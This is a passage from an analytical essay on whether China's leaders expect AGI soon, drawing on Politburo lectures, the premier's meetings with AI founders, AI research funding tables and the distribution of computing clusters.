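| Zheng Nanning | Lectured to the Politburo in 2025 | Machines must perceive, act and adapt in the physical and social world |
| Pan Yunhe | Supplied the research directions in the 2017 AI plan | Unlikely within 60 years, as he saw it in 2016 |
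| Andrew Yao | Received a personal letter from Xi in 2024 | Large models are the foundation, but machines also need embodiment |
| Zhu Songchun | Made proposals to a national advisory body | Machines need values of their own, learned partly by living among people |

Xi's advisers disagree about AGI, so he could not simply adopt their views. Pan's forecast would put AGI in the second half of the 2070s at the earliest, while Gao thinks the transition has started. Gao and Zheng, the two who lectured to the Politburo on AI, also disagree about the route. Gao emphasizes large models, which is closer to the American view, while Zheng emphasizes perception and action, which is closer to the embodied AI view.

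Both AI lecturers have been vocal about AI's risks, and Yao is a leading Chinese participant in the International Dialogues on AI Safety, a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. ChinaTalk's analyst therefore compares Xi's chosen experts to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who warn about advanced AI, rather than to Yann LeCun, who dismisses many of those warnings. The comparison is fair on risk, but Zheng is closer to LeCun than to Hinton on whether AI must learn how the physical world works before it can match people, as LeCun has long argued.

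Xi may have praised Yao in his letter without sharing, or even knowing, Yao's opinions on embodied AI or catastrophic risk. The analyst describes the letter as one of high praise and Yao as a leading figure in training Chinese scientists, which would be reason enough to praise him. The letter does show that concern about AI safety did not keep a scientist from winning Xi's favour.

The way lecturers are chosen also complicates the inference. The analyst says Party staff choose them less for new ideas than "to bring exactly what Xi expects". If so, any agreement between Xi and his lecturers reflects what he already thought rather than what they taught him. But staff probably consider many qualities. Zheng promotes exercise and loyalty to the Party among his students, has experience of state research programmes and works on industrial robots. Staff may have chosen him without considering his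 opinion of AGI.

Lecturers mostly defer to the leaders, though leaders do argue with them. Zhang Baijia recalled that he and his fellow lecturer told the Politburo in 2008 that economic reform would get harder as it deepened, and some leaders replied that it had been harder at the beginning. Lectures can also influence policy. In August 2006 Zhang Li, an education researcher, lectured on school reform, and according to Wu and colleagues, the government announced the following May that trainee teachers at six universities would study free. But the leaders could agree to free tuition without changing their view of the world. Jia Kang described the usual influence of a lecture as "subtle and imperceptible".

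The leaders also hear from many other people. According to Tanaka's summary of a Xinhua report, more than 160 lecturers spoke at 93 sessions between 2002 and July 2014, most often on economics. Interest in technology has grown since. Trivium China's *Politburo gets marching orders for building “future industries”* (2026) found that about a quarter of the current Politburo's study sessions had dealt with it, up from around 15% between 2018 and 2023. That is about six of 24 sessions, and only Zheng's was devoted to AI. Two hours in more than three years is very little time to convince a general secretary that AGI is coming, although he also receives private briefings and reports that never become public.

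Some analysts look for advisers' phrases in later plans, as Qian does with the 15th Five-Year Plan. Pan's case is the best evidence that advisers' ideas reach the plans, because the 2017 plan adopted all five of his research directions. But nobody could have worked out his 60-year forecast from that plan, so an adviser's vocabulary can enter policy without his beliefs about the future.

The order of events doesn't fit a simple account of Zheng's influence. The analyst notes that the government had already named embodied intelligence as one of four priority future industries at the legislature's annual session in March 2025, a month before Zheng lectured. Zheng's other apparent matches with Xi are common phrases. He once spoke of "grabbing with both hands" to describe pursuing basic research and applications together, but the slogan dates from Deng Xiaoping's time. He also called AI a double-edged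 sword, as Xi did in July 2026 and many others have.

Another lecturer, Xue Lan, may have influenced Xi's call in April 2025 for monitoring, early warning and emergency response. Xue, a Tsinghua professor who worries about AI safety, has lectured at study sessions three times, most recently in 2019 on emergency management. The analyst takes Xi's language as a sign that the thinking of people like Xue and Yao has reached the top of the Party. That is plausible, but the government had just been through a pandemic and could have used those terms without an AI expert's influence.

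Zhu's proposals are a better test of what the leaders expect than any phrase they use, because he asked for an expensive national AGI programme. He did so as a member of the Chinese People's Political Consultative Conference, an advisory body that meets each March alongside the legislature. The Politburo's sentence on general AI followed in April 2023, soon after the calls for an AGI "moonshot" at that year's meetings, so proposals like his may have helped to put the term in front of the leaders. But no programme came with the sentence. By the following March, according to the ChinaTalk report that Rinehart quotes, proposals for basic research related to AGI "tend to get sidelined" in favour of industry. ChinaTalk's contributor observed in early 2025 that Xi praised the kind of mobilisation that had produced China's nuclear weapons and first satellite, but had not directed one towards AGI.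 Three years after the moonshot talk, the planners asked the country only to "explore paths" to general AI. If Xi had come to share Zhu's view of the stakes, he could have acted on an existing proposal from a scientist whose institute the state was funding.

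## Meetings with the founders of AI companies after DeepSeek-R1

Premier Li Qiang has consulted people who build large language models at least three times, whereas Zheng Nanning, who lectured to the Politburo on AI in 2025, came from outside that field. Between January 2025 and April 2026, Li invited the founders of DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot AI to give their views at meetings in Beijing. Xi has been in the same room as one of them, Liang Wenfeng of DeepSeek. All three founders talk publicly about building AGI, so the top leadership could have heard about it from people trying to build it as well as from professors.

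### Who met whom

| Date | Leader | Founder | Official subject | Some of the others present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | Li Qiang | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Draft of the year's government work report | Bankers, a university Party secretary, a champion gymnast |
| 17 February 2025 | Xi Jinping | Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek | Private business | The heads of Huawei, BYD, Xiaomi and a dairy company |
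| 19 January 2026 | Li Qiang | Yan Junjie, MiniMax | Drafts of the work report and the 15th Five-Year Plan | The chairman of the national grid company, a badminton champion |
| 10 April 2026 | Li Qiang | Yang Zhilin, Moonshot AI | The economy | An economist at a securities firm, the chairman of a port company |

Liang's first meeting was on the day DeepSeek released R1. According to Geopolitechs, he left for Zhongnanhai, the leadership's compound, after the release around noon, and was the only guest there from a company that makes large language models. A Reuters profile on GDN Online says he was one of nine people invited to speak. The organisers must have chosen him before R1 came out, so they were not reacting to the excitement it caused abroad later that month. Xinhua's *Li chairs symposium to hear suggestions on draft govt work report* (2025), the official English readout, mentions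 neither Liang nor AI. Li talked about fiscal and monetary policy, reform and people's livelihoods.

Four weeks later Xi held a symposium with private entrepreneurs. Fortune (2025) lists six speakers: the heads of Huawei, the electric carmaker BYD, the animal-feed producer New Hope, the chip company Will Semiconductor, the robot maker Unitree and the phone maker Xiaomi. Liang was famous by then but did not speak. He sat in the front row, according to Geopolitechs' *China's President Xi Meets With Chinese Tech Business Leaders*, which also translates the readout. Xi spoke about access to markets and finance, overdue payments to private companies, and officials who impose arbitrary fines. The readout doesn't mention AI.

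ChinaTalk's sceptic notes that the best seats went to hardware companies such as Huawei, Xiaomi and BYD. The believer replies that Huawei designs China's AI chips. The choice of speakers is better evidence than the seating. If Xi had been thinking about AGI, Liang would have been the obvious person to call on, but he did not speak. The speaker whose business came closest to AI research was the founder of Unitree, which makes robots, and Beijing had wanted more robots well before DeepSeek became famous.

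Yan's meeting in January 2026 is more interesting because the participants were discussing the draft of the 15th Five-Year Plan, and the final version includes an instruction to officials to explore paths to general AI. 人民網's *新年最初の総理座談会に上場直後のAI関連企業CEOが出席* (2026), a report on the Japanese site of *People's Daily*, lists all nine speakers, including Yu Xiaohui, who lectured to the Politburo on future industries 11 days later. Yan or Yu could have asked for the clause on general AI, but the authorities did not publish what either of them said. The planners could just as easily have taken the wording from Beijing's city government, which had used nearly the same phrase in 2023.

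The Japanese report also calls MiniMax a "general-purpose AI" (汎用AI) company and describes products that let people chat with virtual characters or generate videos. So a Party outlet used the term for products already on sale, even in an article about a founder who wants AGI.

After the April 2026 meeting, Trivium China's *Li Qiang invites Moonshot AI to econ symposium* (2026) observed that senior leaders had now met nearly every major Chinese developer of foundation models. It is less clear whether they have met Z.ai, also known as Zhipu. Neither state media nor reporters named its founder, Tang Jie, or its chief executive, Zhang Peng, among the attendees of the four meetings in the table. Li held another symposium on the economy that July, but Xinhua's *China's premier chairs symposium on economic situation involving experts, entrepreneurs* (2026) doesn't identify any of the guests.

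Xi also spoke about AI on a visit to Shanghai in April 2025, the month of the Politburo's study session on AI. He called it an industry that "belongs to young people" and said that the technology was entering a phase of explosive growth, according to Fudan University's *Governance Events* (2026). He also praised the city's network of large-model companies and told it to take the lead in developing and governing AI. These are among his warmest words about the companies that build models. But "explosive growth" could describe either a booming industry or machines that improve themselves, and Xi was speaking about an industry.

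Xi's first trip of 2026, on 9 February, had a different emphasis. He visited a Beijing technology park devoted to "IT application innovation", the official name for replacing foreign hardware and software with Chinese products. China Policy's *Xi signals shift in PRC's innovation approach* explains that the leadership uses the first visit of the year to show officials what to concentrate on, and that Xinhua presented this one as a signal about self-reliance.

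### What the founders say they are building

Liang told an interviewer in 2024 that "our destination is AGI". Chan (2026), in *Does China care about AGI?*, notes that he used the English letters, which avoids the ambiguity of the Chinese phrase. Yang has called AGI "the only meaningful thing to do in the next 10 years", according to ChinaTalk, and he named Moonshot after the goal of reaching AGI. Yan has compared the road to AGI with the Long March, the Communists' retreat across China in the 1930s, which the Party remembers as a feat of endurance. The comparison suggests that he expects a long, hard journey.

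Z.ai's leaders are equally open. Zhang says the company exists to explore what AGI ultimately is, not simply to make money. Tang says its research concerns superintelligence and "superalignment", the problem of keeping systems more capable than people under control. Other executives are more doubtful. Robin Li, Baidu's head, has said that the most powerful AI is still far from AGI and that nobody yet knows how to get there.

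Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, made the boldest statement in a speech in the autumn of 2025. He defined AGI as a system with human-level general cognitive abilities and said that the industry now regarded it as a certainty. AI would then become a superintelligence, he said, surpassing people and continuing to improve itself. Given these definitions, his terms can't be translated as anything more modest. He had a commercial motive, though, since Alibaba sells the computing power that such systems would need. Earlier that year he had argued that AGI would create the world's largest industry, because wages make up half of the world's economic output.

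Johnson quotes Wu's speech as a sign that "the Party-state now views general intelligence as both attainable and necessary". That doesn't follow, because Wu runs a private company and there is no record that he has briefed Xi or Li. Alibaba's founder, Jack Ma, rather than Wu, sat in the front row in February 2025, seven months before Wu's speech. Chan makes better use of the founders' statements, arguing that if Beijing were hiding a programme to build AGI, it would probably stop prominent executives from talking about AGI so often. Their freedom to do so suggests that officials don't regard the subject as secret or embarrassing.

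Any leader who read the Party's own newspaper had met a fairly strong definition of general AI about a year and a half before R1, so the leaders did not need the founders to introduce them to the idea. Chan translates the *People's Daily* article that explained the Politburo's use of "general AI" in 2023. It says that general AI is also called strong AI and can draw inferences from one case to another as people do. ChinaTalk's sceptic cites the article for its distinction between general and specialised AI but leaves out this comparison with people.

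The founders would have given China's leaders a less urgent account of AGI than the one common in America. Chan observes that Chinese technology leaders who talk about AGI don't give the very short timetables common in America and rarely describe a winner-takes-all contest. At AGI-Next, a public conference held by Z.ai and Tsinghua University in January 2026, Yao Shunyu, an AI scientist at Tencent who had worked at OpenAI, said that once somebody shows that a technical path works, Chinese teams can quickly copy it and sometimes do better. Another speaker, Yang Qiang, compared AI with the internet, which began in the United States before Chinese companies caught up and took the lead in consumer products.

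ChinaTalk's *The All-Star Chinese AI Conversation of 2026* translates more of the discussion. Yao mainly worried about whether China could make its own lithography machines (which print the circuits on chips), whether Chinese businesses would pay for AI, and whether enough researchers would take risks on unproven ideas. If a premier asked people like Yao what they needed, he would hear about chips and customers, which are problems for industrial policy.

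So a leader who believed most of what these people say would accept the third of the four claims, that AGI will arrive at some point. He would have less reason to accept the fourth, that AGI will come within years and settle the rivalry between China and the United States. Wu's account is the exception, because Wu expects machines that keep improving themselves.

### The work report, state money and travel limits

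Li delivered the 2025 government work report six weeks after he consulted Liang on the draft. Its instructions on AI were still about applications, from large models to AI phones. ChinaTalk's sceptic concludes that if Liang had hoped to persuade Li to push for AGI, he "came out empty-handed". But nobody outside the meeting knows what Liang asked for, and he may have wanted what the report promised. Officials had also written a draft before the meeting, so one speech among nine was unlikely to change its direction.

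According to China Policy, Chen Changsheng, deputy head of the group that drafted the report, later listed its AI priorities as specialised models, smart devices, and the use of AI in industry, farming and services. He also said that global markets were reassessing Chinese assets, partly because of AI. That remark fits a mainly economic interest in DeepSeek.

Li has kept to the same subject since. Xinhua's *Chinese premier calls for comprehensive push in AI innovation, application* (2026) reports that he led a State Council study session on AI in February 2026 and called for progress in research, industry and applications together. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Premier Li Qiang urges faster adoption of industrial AI*, citing the South China Morning Post, reports that he asked for faster use of AI in manufacturing after hearing from Yang in April. He repeated the point in May while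 touring technology companies in Beijing, and in July he called for large-scale commercial use of AI. The founders may have told him about AGI each time, but his public instructions to officials did not change.

Ding Xuexiang, the vice premier who leads the Party's science and technology commission, attended Xi's symposium in February 2025. In the same period he said that China would not "blindly follow trends or engage in unrestrained international competition" in AI. ChinaTalk's believer dismisses this as diplomacy meant to calm Americans. That may be right, but it is the only comment from the top leadership in those weeks that was directly about racing.

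In May 2026, less than six weeks after Yang met Li, Yicai Global (2026) relayed a report that China Mobile, a state-owned phone company, and a Beijing government fund for AI had become shareholders in Moonshot. They may have taken the premier's invitation as a sign of approval. They may also have wanted part of a company whose value was rising fast, as Alibaba and Tencent did when they invested earlier. State investors had put money into Z.ai in March 2025 without any publicised meeting of this kind, so state investment evidently does not require an invitation from the premier.

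The government also seems to have tightened its control over the people who build AI models. In early 2025, American news organisations, citing unnamed sources, reported that Chinese officials had advised leading AI researchers and founders not to visit the United States, and that some DeepSeek employees could no longer travel abroad freely. Because such restrictions reduce researchers' contact with foreign colleagues and make it harder for companies to recruit, they are stronger evidence of what officials think than a meeting with founders. They show that officials think these people know valuable things, and perhaps that officials fear an arrest like that of Huawei's finance chief in Canada in 2018.

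These limits don't show that officials expect AGI, since a government could impose the same ones on designers of jet engines. If officials believed DeepSeek's staff knew how to build a decisive weapon, it would be strange to let the company publish its models for anyone to download, as it did with R1.

### What happened to Jack Ma

In 2013 Li Keqiang, then premier, invited Jack Ma to exclusive symposia and praised Alibaba for creating jobs. In November 2020 the authorities halted the stock-market listing of Ant Group, Alibaba's financial affiliate, and Alibaba became a target of the regulatory crackdown on technology companies. Ma then stayed out of public view for most of the next few years. He reappeared in the front row at Xi's symposium in February 2025.

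Ma's story suggests that a meeting is a poor guide to how the state will later treat a company, and an even poorer guide to whether leaders share its founder's beliefs. It is only one case, though, and seven years passed between the invitations and the halted listing. The policy that followed Ma's meetings is more instructive. In 2015 the government launched an "Internet+" programme to spread the internet through the economy, and Chan thinks the AI+ initiative closely resembles it. In both cases leaders welcomed the founders of successful companies and then asked the rest of the economy to use the technology.

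RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, interprets Ma's reappearance as a sign that the government was moving from strict regulation of private companies to support. Two other events on the day of the symposium, 17 February 2025, support this interpretation. The Supreme People's Court published six cases in which courts had protected companies' reputations, and leaders of the legislature scheduled a review of a draft law to promote the private economy. Xi had held two such symposia before, in 2018, when entrepreneurs feared that the state was pushing them aside, and in 2020, during the pandemic. The 2018 symposium took place the day after the Politburo's first study session on AI, but it dealt with taxes, loans and fair competition. The aim of reassuring private business is enough to explain the 2025 symposium, including Liang's presence, because he was then the country's most admired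 entrepreneur.

RIETI also takes Liang's attendance as proof that AI is a core part of China's national strategy, but the government had been saying so since 2017.

Support for private business explains Li's meetings less well. He could have invited any entrepreneur, but he chose the founder of a language-model company three times in 15 months. Pride in companies that compete with American ones probably played a part. The Japanese site of *People's Daily* boasts that MiniMax went public faster after its founding than any other AI company. The meetings were about growth, so Li must also have wanted to know what the technology could do for it.

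Supervision is harder to separate from support, because the Party tends to combine them. At the 2025 symposium Xi promised private companies fair treatment, told their owners to be patriotic, and warned that no company could escape responsibility for breaking the law. AI companies already knew how much they depended on officials. Baidu showed its chatbot in March 2023 but had to wait months for new rules and a licence before releasing it to the general public. An invitation to Zhongnanhai both honours a founder and reminds him of that power.

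None of these motives rules out an interest in AGI, and Li may well have asked Liang, Yan or Yang how close they thought it was. But he met each of them as one guest among several, at a general discussion of the economy. A premier who thought that one of their companies might soon build AI that would decide the contest with the United States would have good reason to meet its founder alone and repeatedly. Chinese leaders can hold such meetings without announcing them, so the lack of news reports is only weak evidence that none took place.

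## Spending, computing power and national projects

Spending and the allocation of AI chips can be stronger evidence of what China's leaders believe than many speeches, because they are harder to fake. Premier Li Qiang could easily invite a founder to Zhongnanhai without sharing the founder's beliefs about AGI, since the meeting would take only an afternoon. But if the state gives 100,000 AI chips to one laboratory, Alibaba, the hospitals and the armed forces can't use them. A leader may talk about AGI to impress foreigners, or avoid the word so as not to alarm them, but he is unlikely to spend hundreds of billions of yuan for the sake of appearances.

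Even an expensive action is evidence of a belief only if people without that belief would be much less likely to take it. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an observer thinks there is a 25% chance that Xi expects AGI within years and expects it to settle the rivalry with the United States. Suppose also that there is a 70% chance that a leader with this belief would have set up a national AGI project by now, and a 5% chance that a leader without it would have. If the observer discovers such a project, the estimate should rise from 25% to about 82%. If a thorough search finds none, it should fall to about 10%. Heavy spending on chip factories, which either leader would order with a probability of 90%, should leave the estimate at 25%, however much the factories cost.

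### What a leader who expected AGI soon would do

A leader who expected AGI within years, and thought that the winner would dominate everyone else, would have good reason to do four things:

- Pool scarce chips. Developers train a large model on thousands of chips wired together so that they work as one machine. Chips scattered across fifty cities can't easily do this, although they can answer users' questions perfectly well.
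- Fund one or two laboratories. Ten laboratories with a tenth of the chips each would train ten smaller models.
- Impose secrecy. A decisive lead would be worth little if rivals could download the model.
- Set up a command structure. Ministries, provinces and companies all have their own uses for chips, so somebody would need the power to overrule them.

A leader who mainly wanted AI in factories and hospitals would have little reason to do any of this.

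A leader might also expect AGI soon and leave the work to companies. The US government has not gathered the country's chips into a state laboratory, although many of its officials talk about a race. But American companies can raise hundreds of billions of dollars privately. Chinese AI companies have less money and fewer good chips, so a Chinese leader in a hurry would have more reason to step in. The lack of a state project is therefore stronger evidence that Xi does not expect AGI soon than it would be for an American president, though it is not proof.

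### The megaproject that followed the 2017 plan

The 2017 AI plan led to a research programme that officials called a "megaproject" (重大项目). The Ministry of Science and Technology ran it like an ordinary research fund, by publishing calls for proposals. The first was *科技创新2030—“新一代人工智能”重大项目2018年度项目申报指南* (2018), and the calls for 2020, 2021 and 2022 have the same title apart from the year.

| Call | State money (million yuan) | Research tasks | Average per task (million yuan) |
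|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 870 | 16 | 54 |
| 2020 | 560 | 22 | 25 |
| 2021 | 534 | 21 | 25 |
| 2022 | 472 | 16 | 30 |

The four calls add up to 2.44 billion yuan, or about $350 million, which is close to the $300 million that ChinaTalk's sceptic gives for the whole megaproject. The total averages roughly $70 million a year over the five years from 2018 to 2022. The ministry divided the money among 75 tasks and let as many as ten institutions share a project. Ten institutions splitting 25 million yuan evenly would each receive about $360,000.

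The ministry also expected applicants to contribute funding. In 2021 most applied projects had to raise at least two yuan for every yuan from the state, and two farming projects, one of them on diagnosing livestock diseases, had to raise four. In 2022 the ministry set aside 40 million yuan for young scientists, in grants of up to 5 million each. This is a sensible way to support a research community but an unlikely way to organise a race to AGI. The calls for proposals support the sceptic's description of the programme as a mechanism for funding dozens of small research projects.

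The megaproject was only part of what the state spent on AI research. A study published by CDTI (2023), Spain's innovation agency, describes a "1+N" approach, with one megaproject and other AI topics added to existing programmes. The American Science & Technology Policy Institute tried to compare this spending with Washington's and arrived at a minimum of $138 million. That figure covers only spending at least partly comparable with American non-defence research, and it leaves out neighbouring fields such as robotics, which may also include AI. The largest sums that Chinese officials announced were for government guidance funds, which invest state money alongside other investors' money. The institute concluded that these were not comparable with a research budget. China's total was therefore probably well above the megaproject's budget, but no one knows by how much.

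A successor programme is now running. In November 2025 its office invited proposals for a first batch of projects, and foreign scientists employed by institutions on the mainland could apply to lead them, according to the Shanghai government's *Application guidelines released for first-batch 2025 projects under China's AI initiative* (2025). The office's first call for 2026 has six two-year tasks in four areas. One task is to build "scientific agents" that form hypotheses, design experiments and analyse the results. This is more ambitious than anything in the industry ministry's 2023 competition, and many people expect AI that can do research to lead to AGI. But the office wants the agents to specialise in particular sciences, and it asks applicants to make their results more open and to use more domestic technology.

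The 2026 call may not list all of the programme's tasks. One of the programme's aims is to widen the use of AI in defence, and the call's title describes the six tasks as "public projects" (公开项目), which suggests that the office may have others that it does not announce.

### State money and private money

Much larger sums went to chips and data centres. In early 2025 ChinaTalk's believer cited three of them as signs of a race. The third round of the state's "Big Fund", which invests in domestic chipmaking, had $47 billion. The state-owned Bank of China promised 1 trillion yuan for AI over five years. Alibaba, a private company, planned to spend more than 380 billion yuan on cloud computing and AI infrastructure over three years, more than its entire capital spending from 2015 to 2024.

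More recent figures are bigger. In June 2026, Bloomberg's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout* (2026) reported, citing unnamed sources, that government agencies were drafting a five-year plan to spend about 2 trillion yuan on data centres. State companies such as China Mobile and China Telecom would run most of them. At the end of July, the state planning agency said it expected 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment in computing networks between 2026 and 2030, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026).

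| Plan | Whose money | Total | Average per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research megaproject, 2018–2022 | State budget | 2.4 billion yuan | $70 million |
| Third chip fund | State-backed fund | $47 billion | $9.4 billion, if spent in five years |
| Bank of China's AI programme | State-owned bank | 1 trillion yuan over five years | $28 billion |
| Draft data-centre plan | State firms would run most sites | 2 trillion yuan over five years | $59 billion |
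| All computing networks, 2026–2030 | Mainly companies | 4 trillion yuan | $118 billion |
| Alibaba's plan | Private company | 380 billion yuan over three years | $17.5 billion |

These sums overlap, so adding them would be misleading. A loan from the Bank of China might pay for a data centre that the planning agency also counts in its 4 trillion yuan. State and private money are also hard to separate, because "enterprise investment" in China can include spending by state-owned companies. The planning agency stressed the opportunities for private investors, while Bloomberg's sources described a network that state firms would mostly run.

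The Bank of China's announcement comes closest to a statement of belief by the state. The bank's chairman, Ge Haijiao, said that large models were profoundly shaping the global political and economic order, and called them a strategic pillar of national security. Several ministries attended the launch, as did Zhang Peng of Z.ai and Zhou Bowen of the Shanghai AI Laboratory. The bank planned to provide loans, bonds, shares, insurance and leasing for chips, data, robots, new materials, drones and other low-altitude aircraft, and biological manufacturing. Borrowers have to repay loans, which rules out most research with no product in sight. ChinaTalk's sceptic adds that Chinese state banks are famously averse to risk. But Ge named computing centres in the eight designated hubs as a priority, so some of the money probably went to large installations.

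Chinese banks also lend heavily to technology companies that have nothing to do with AGI. Paul Triolo, in DigiChina's forum on the 15th Five-Year Plan, puts loans to small and medium-sized technology firms at 3.63 trillion yuan at the end of 2025. The Bank of China's 200 billion yuan a year is large but not out of proportion to that total. The State Council's planners also want a national venture-capital guidance fund to contribute, and they ask investors to "invest early, invest small, invest for the long term". Taking many small stakes in young companies is better suited to building an industry than to concentrating resources in one laboratory.

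### The American comparison

In April 2026, four American companies, Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta, planned to invest up to $725 billion that year, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). By the autumn the forecast had risen to as much as $740 billion. The four spent $207 billion in the third quarter, up from $113 billion a year earlier, according to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, which relays the Financial Times. LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026) puts Amazon's share at about $220 billion. That is nearly twice what China's planners expect the whole country to invest in computing networks in an average year, although Amazon's figure also includes warehouses.

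China's private companies have begun to spend much more. City News Service's *As the Cost of Building AI Soars* (2026) reports that Tencent invested 81.4 billion yuan (about $12 billion) in the third quarter of 2026, more than in the whole of 2025, and that Alibaba invested 50.5 billion, up 60% on a year earlier. Together they spent about a tenth as much as the four American companies. The Straits Times' *TikTok owner ByteDance said to weigh spending as much as $89 billion* (2026) reports that ByteDance discussed spending as much as $70 billion in 2026, up from about $25 billion in 2025 (the title gives the sum in Singapore dollars). The company's figures were preliminary. Ke Yan, a Singapore analyst, told the newspaper that the gap with American firms was narrower than it looked because data centres cost much less to build in China.

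Spending as a share of revenue is a better measure of a company's conviction than spending in dollars, and Tencent and Google each put about 40% of their quarterly revenue into AI infrastructure. By late 2026, the sceptic's claim from early 2025 that nothing in China came near America's "AGI fever" had therefore become doubtful as a claim about companies.

But this is evidence of company boards' beliefs rather than Xi's. Alibaba would need most of the same data centres to sell cloud services to shops and banks even if Eddie Wu had no interest in AGI. The company was also on schedule before the latest increase, having invested 126 billion yuan in the year to March 2026, almost exactly a third of its three-year plan. The American figures are no better a guide to what Washington believes. ChinaTalk's sceptic compares the Bank of China's $28 billion a year with the $100 billion a year intended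 for Stargate, the data-centre project of OpenAI and its partners. Since one is a Chinese state bank and the others are American private investors, the comparison shows that China had less money behind AI, but not that its leaders expected less from it.

### Idle data centres and a national network

China's government has more direct control over where computing power goes. Its "Eastern data, western computing" programme moves computing work from the crowded east to western regions with cheaper land and more electricity. Planners also want a national integrated computing network (全国一体化算力网), which would let a company or university use spare capacity anywhere in the country.

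Waste explains much of this. Kendra Schaefer of Trivium China, in the DigiChina forum, describes local governments racing to build data centres to meet digitisation targets, often without enough electricity or customers. She also cites a state-backed think tank's estimate that China's cloud utilisation rate is about 28%, compared with roughly 60% in the United States. She attributes the gap to state-owned companies and government agencies, which have long run computers on their own premises instead of renting capacity from large cloud providers. ChinaTalk's sceptic estimated that China had added more than a million AI chips in 2024, enough for several clusters of 100,000, but had spread them across small sites where many were underused. In 2025 Xi complained that provinces were all building the same things, including computing power. Schaefer sees the network mainly as a way to get more work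 out of chips China already has, because the state can do little to get better chips sooner.

By August 2026 officials were monitoring over 60% of the country's computing power through a single trial platform, according to HK01's *中國首個全國產10萬卡AI超集群投用 算力相當全人類計算200年*, which relays state television. This is the closest evidence of a central command over chips, since officials could use the platform to find idle capacity and then order its owners to hand it over. But officials say the platform serves more than a hundred uses, and sending jobs to distant data centres suits many small tasks better than training one very large model.

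### From studying ultra-large clusters to building them

The 15th Five-Year Plan includes the line 论证建设超大规模智算集群, "study the case for building ultra-large AI computing clusters". The verb 论证 (*lùnzhèng*) means to examine whether something is justified and feasible. The plan uses the same pair of verbs, 论证建设, for an international research station on the Moon, but uses "speed up construction" for ordinary computing clusters at the national hubs. It also calls for companies to build and run computing facilities on market terms, and for small firms to pay less for computing. Its general rule for infrastructure is to build "moderately ahead" of need but "not excessively ahead".

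The plan's clause on studying the case for ultra-large clusters quickly went out of date, though on its own it suggests a leadership in no hurry. ECNS's *China launches largest AI4S computing cluster with 60,000 chips* (2026) notes that the premier's work report, from the same month as the plan, listed such clusters as a national priority. On 10 July the computer maker Sugon completed Sugon 8000 in Zhengzhou, China's first cluster of 100,000 AI processors made entirely in the country. Global Times' *Small build, massive computing* (2026) describes 1,600 kilometres of cable and 1,500 tons of hardware in a hall of 2,000 square metres. Engineers could hardly have designed and built all that in the four months after the plan's adoption, so the work had almost certainly begun while planners were still drafting the clause.

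On 7 September the industry ministry published its own five-year plan for the communications industry. The Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reports that the plan calls for "orderly" deployment of clusters of 10,000, 100,000 and more processors, and that the ministry expects 3.8 trillion yuan of investment in information infrastructure by 2030. In 2023 the same ministry had asked for clusters of at least 1,024 processors, so the official idea of a large cluster grew about a hundredfold in three years. ChinaTalk's sceptic had argued partly from the fact that nobody in China was building at the 100,000 scale, which is no longer true.

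The uses of Sugon 8000 are more revealing than its size. At a conference in October, Sugon presented ten pieces of research done on the machine, on subjects including the properties of materials, simulations of celestial bodies, weather, crop breeding and energy, according to Global Times' *China unveils first 100,000-card AI supercluster hardware, showcases 10 frontier research applications* (2026). Programmers have adapted more than 300 applications in over 30 fields to it, and Sugon says it will serve universities, companies and even individuals. The machine can also train large models, and more than 20 applications already run across the whole of it, so the state could reserve it for one AGI laboratory, but there is no sign that it has.

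State companies are also building clusters for large models. China Telecom has opened one with 10,000 processors in southern China, and says it will cut the time needed to train a trillion-parameter model from a year to about six months. That helps Chinese developers keep up, but a government racing to build AGI would be unlikely to accept six months per model while a machine ten times larger was being used to simulate stars.

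The state also continues to spread its chips across many sites. At the end of 2025 China had 42 large AI clusters, according to CCPIT (2026), the country's trade promotion council. By the middle of 2026 it had 52 centres with more than 10,000 processors each, according to *China plans to quadruple computing power for AI* (2026). Together those centres must hold over 520,000 processors, enough for five machines the size of Sugon 8000 if the processors were similar and were moved together.

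The ministry's target for 2030 points the same way. It wants AI computing capacity to grow about 44% a year, from 1,590 exaflops in 2025 to 9,800 in 2030 (an exaflop is a billion billion calculations a second). But by the end of June 2026 capacity had reached 2,185 exaflops, 177% more than a year earlier, so the ministry can meet its target even if growth slows sharply. A shortage of chips might explain the modest target, as might officials' habit of setting targets they are sure to beat. Still, a government planning a rapid build-up would not normally set a target that allows growth to slow so much.

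### Low spending can hide a strong belief

ChinaTalk's believer says that China would have built bigger clusters if it had had the chips. Events in autumn 2026 made this argument much stronger. In November the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' remote use of advanced Nvidia chips in foreign data centres, which many had been renting to train their best models. *Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, a Reuters report in the Straits Times, describes the effects. Sources expected Tencent to spend less in 2027 than in 2026, and AI investment by Chinese cloud companies as a whole to grow more slowly. Domestic factories could not make enough chips to fill the gap.

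A company's AI spending and data-centre targets can change quickly for reasons unrelated to its leaders' belief in AGI, as Alibaba's case shows. On 17 November an Alibaba Cloud executive in Hong Kong said the company would spend far more than 380 billion yuan on AI over the next five years and reach 20 gigawatts of data centres by 2032, according to HK01's *阿里雲估AI開支將超3800億 擴展在港數據中心* (2026). Two days later Eddie Wu told investors that the company might lower the 20-gigawatt target. Wu had not stopped believing in AGI in those two days, but an observer who had only the spending figures for 2027 might conclude that he had.

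So a low total is weak evidence of what either Wu or Xi expects. Older comparisons with American budgets are weak evidence too, because Washington was already limiting sales of advanced chips to China when Alibaba made its original plan.

But a chip shortage limits how much computing power a country can buy without forcing officials to spread it so widely. If anything, it should push them to concentrate it, since a government with few chips has to choose between supplying hospitals and supplying an AGI laboratory. The scattered centres, the cheap computing for small firms and the simulations on Sugon 8000 are therefore better evidence than any total for spending or computing power. They suggest that when Chinese officials have had to choose, they have mostly spread computing power widely.

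### High spending doesn't need AGI to explain it

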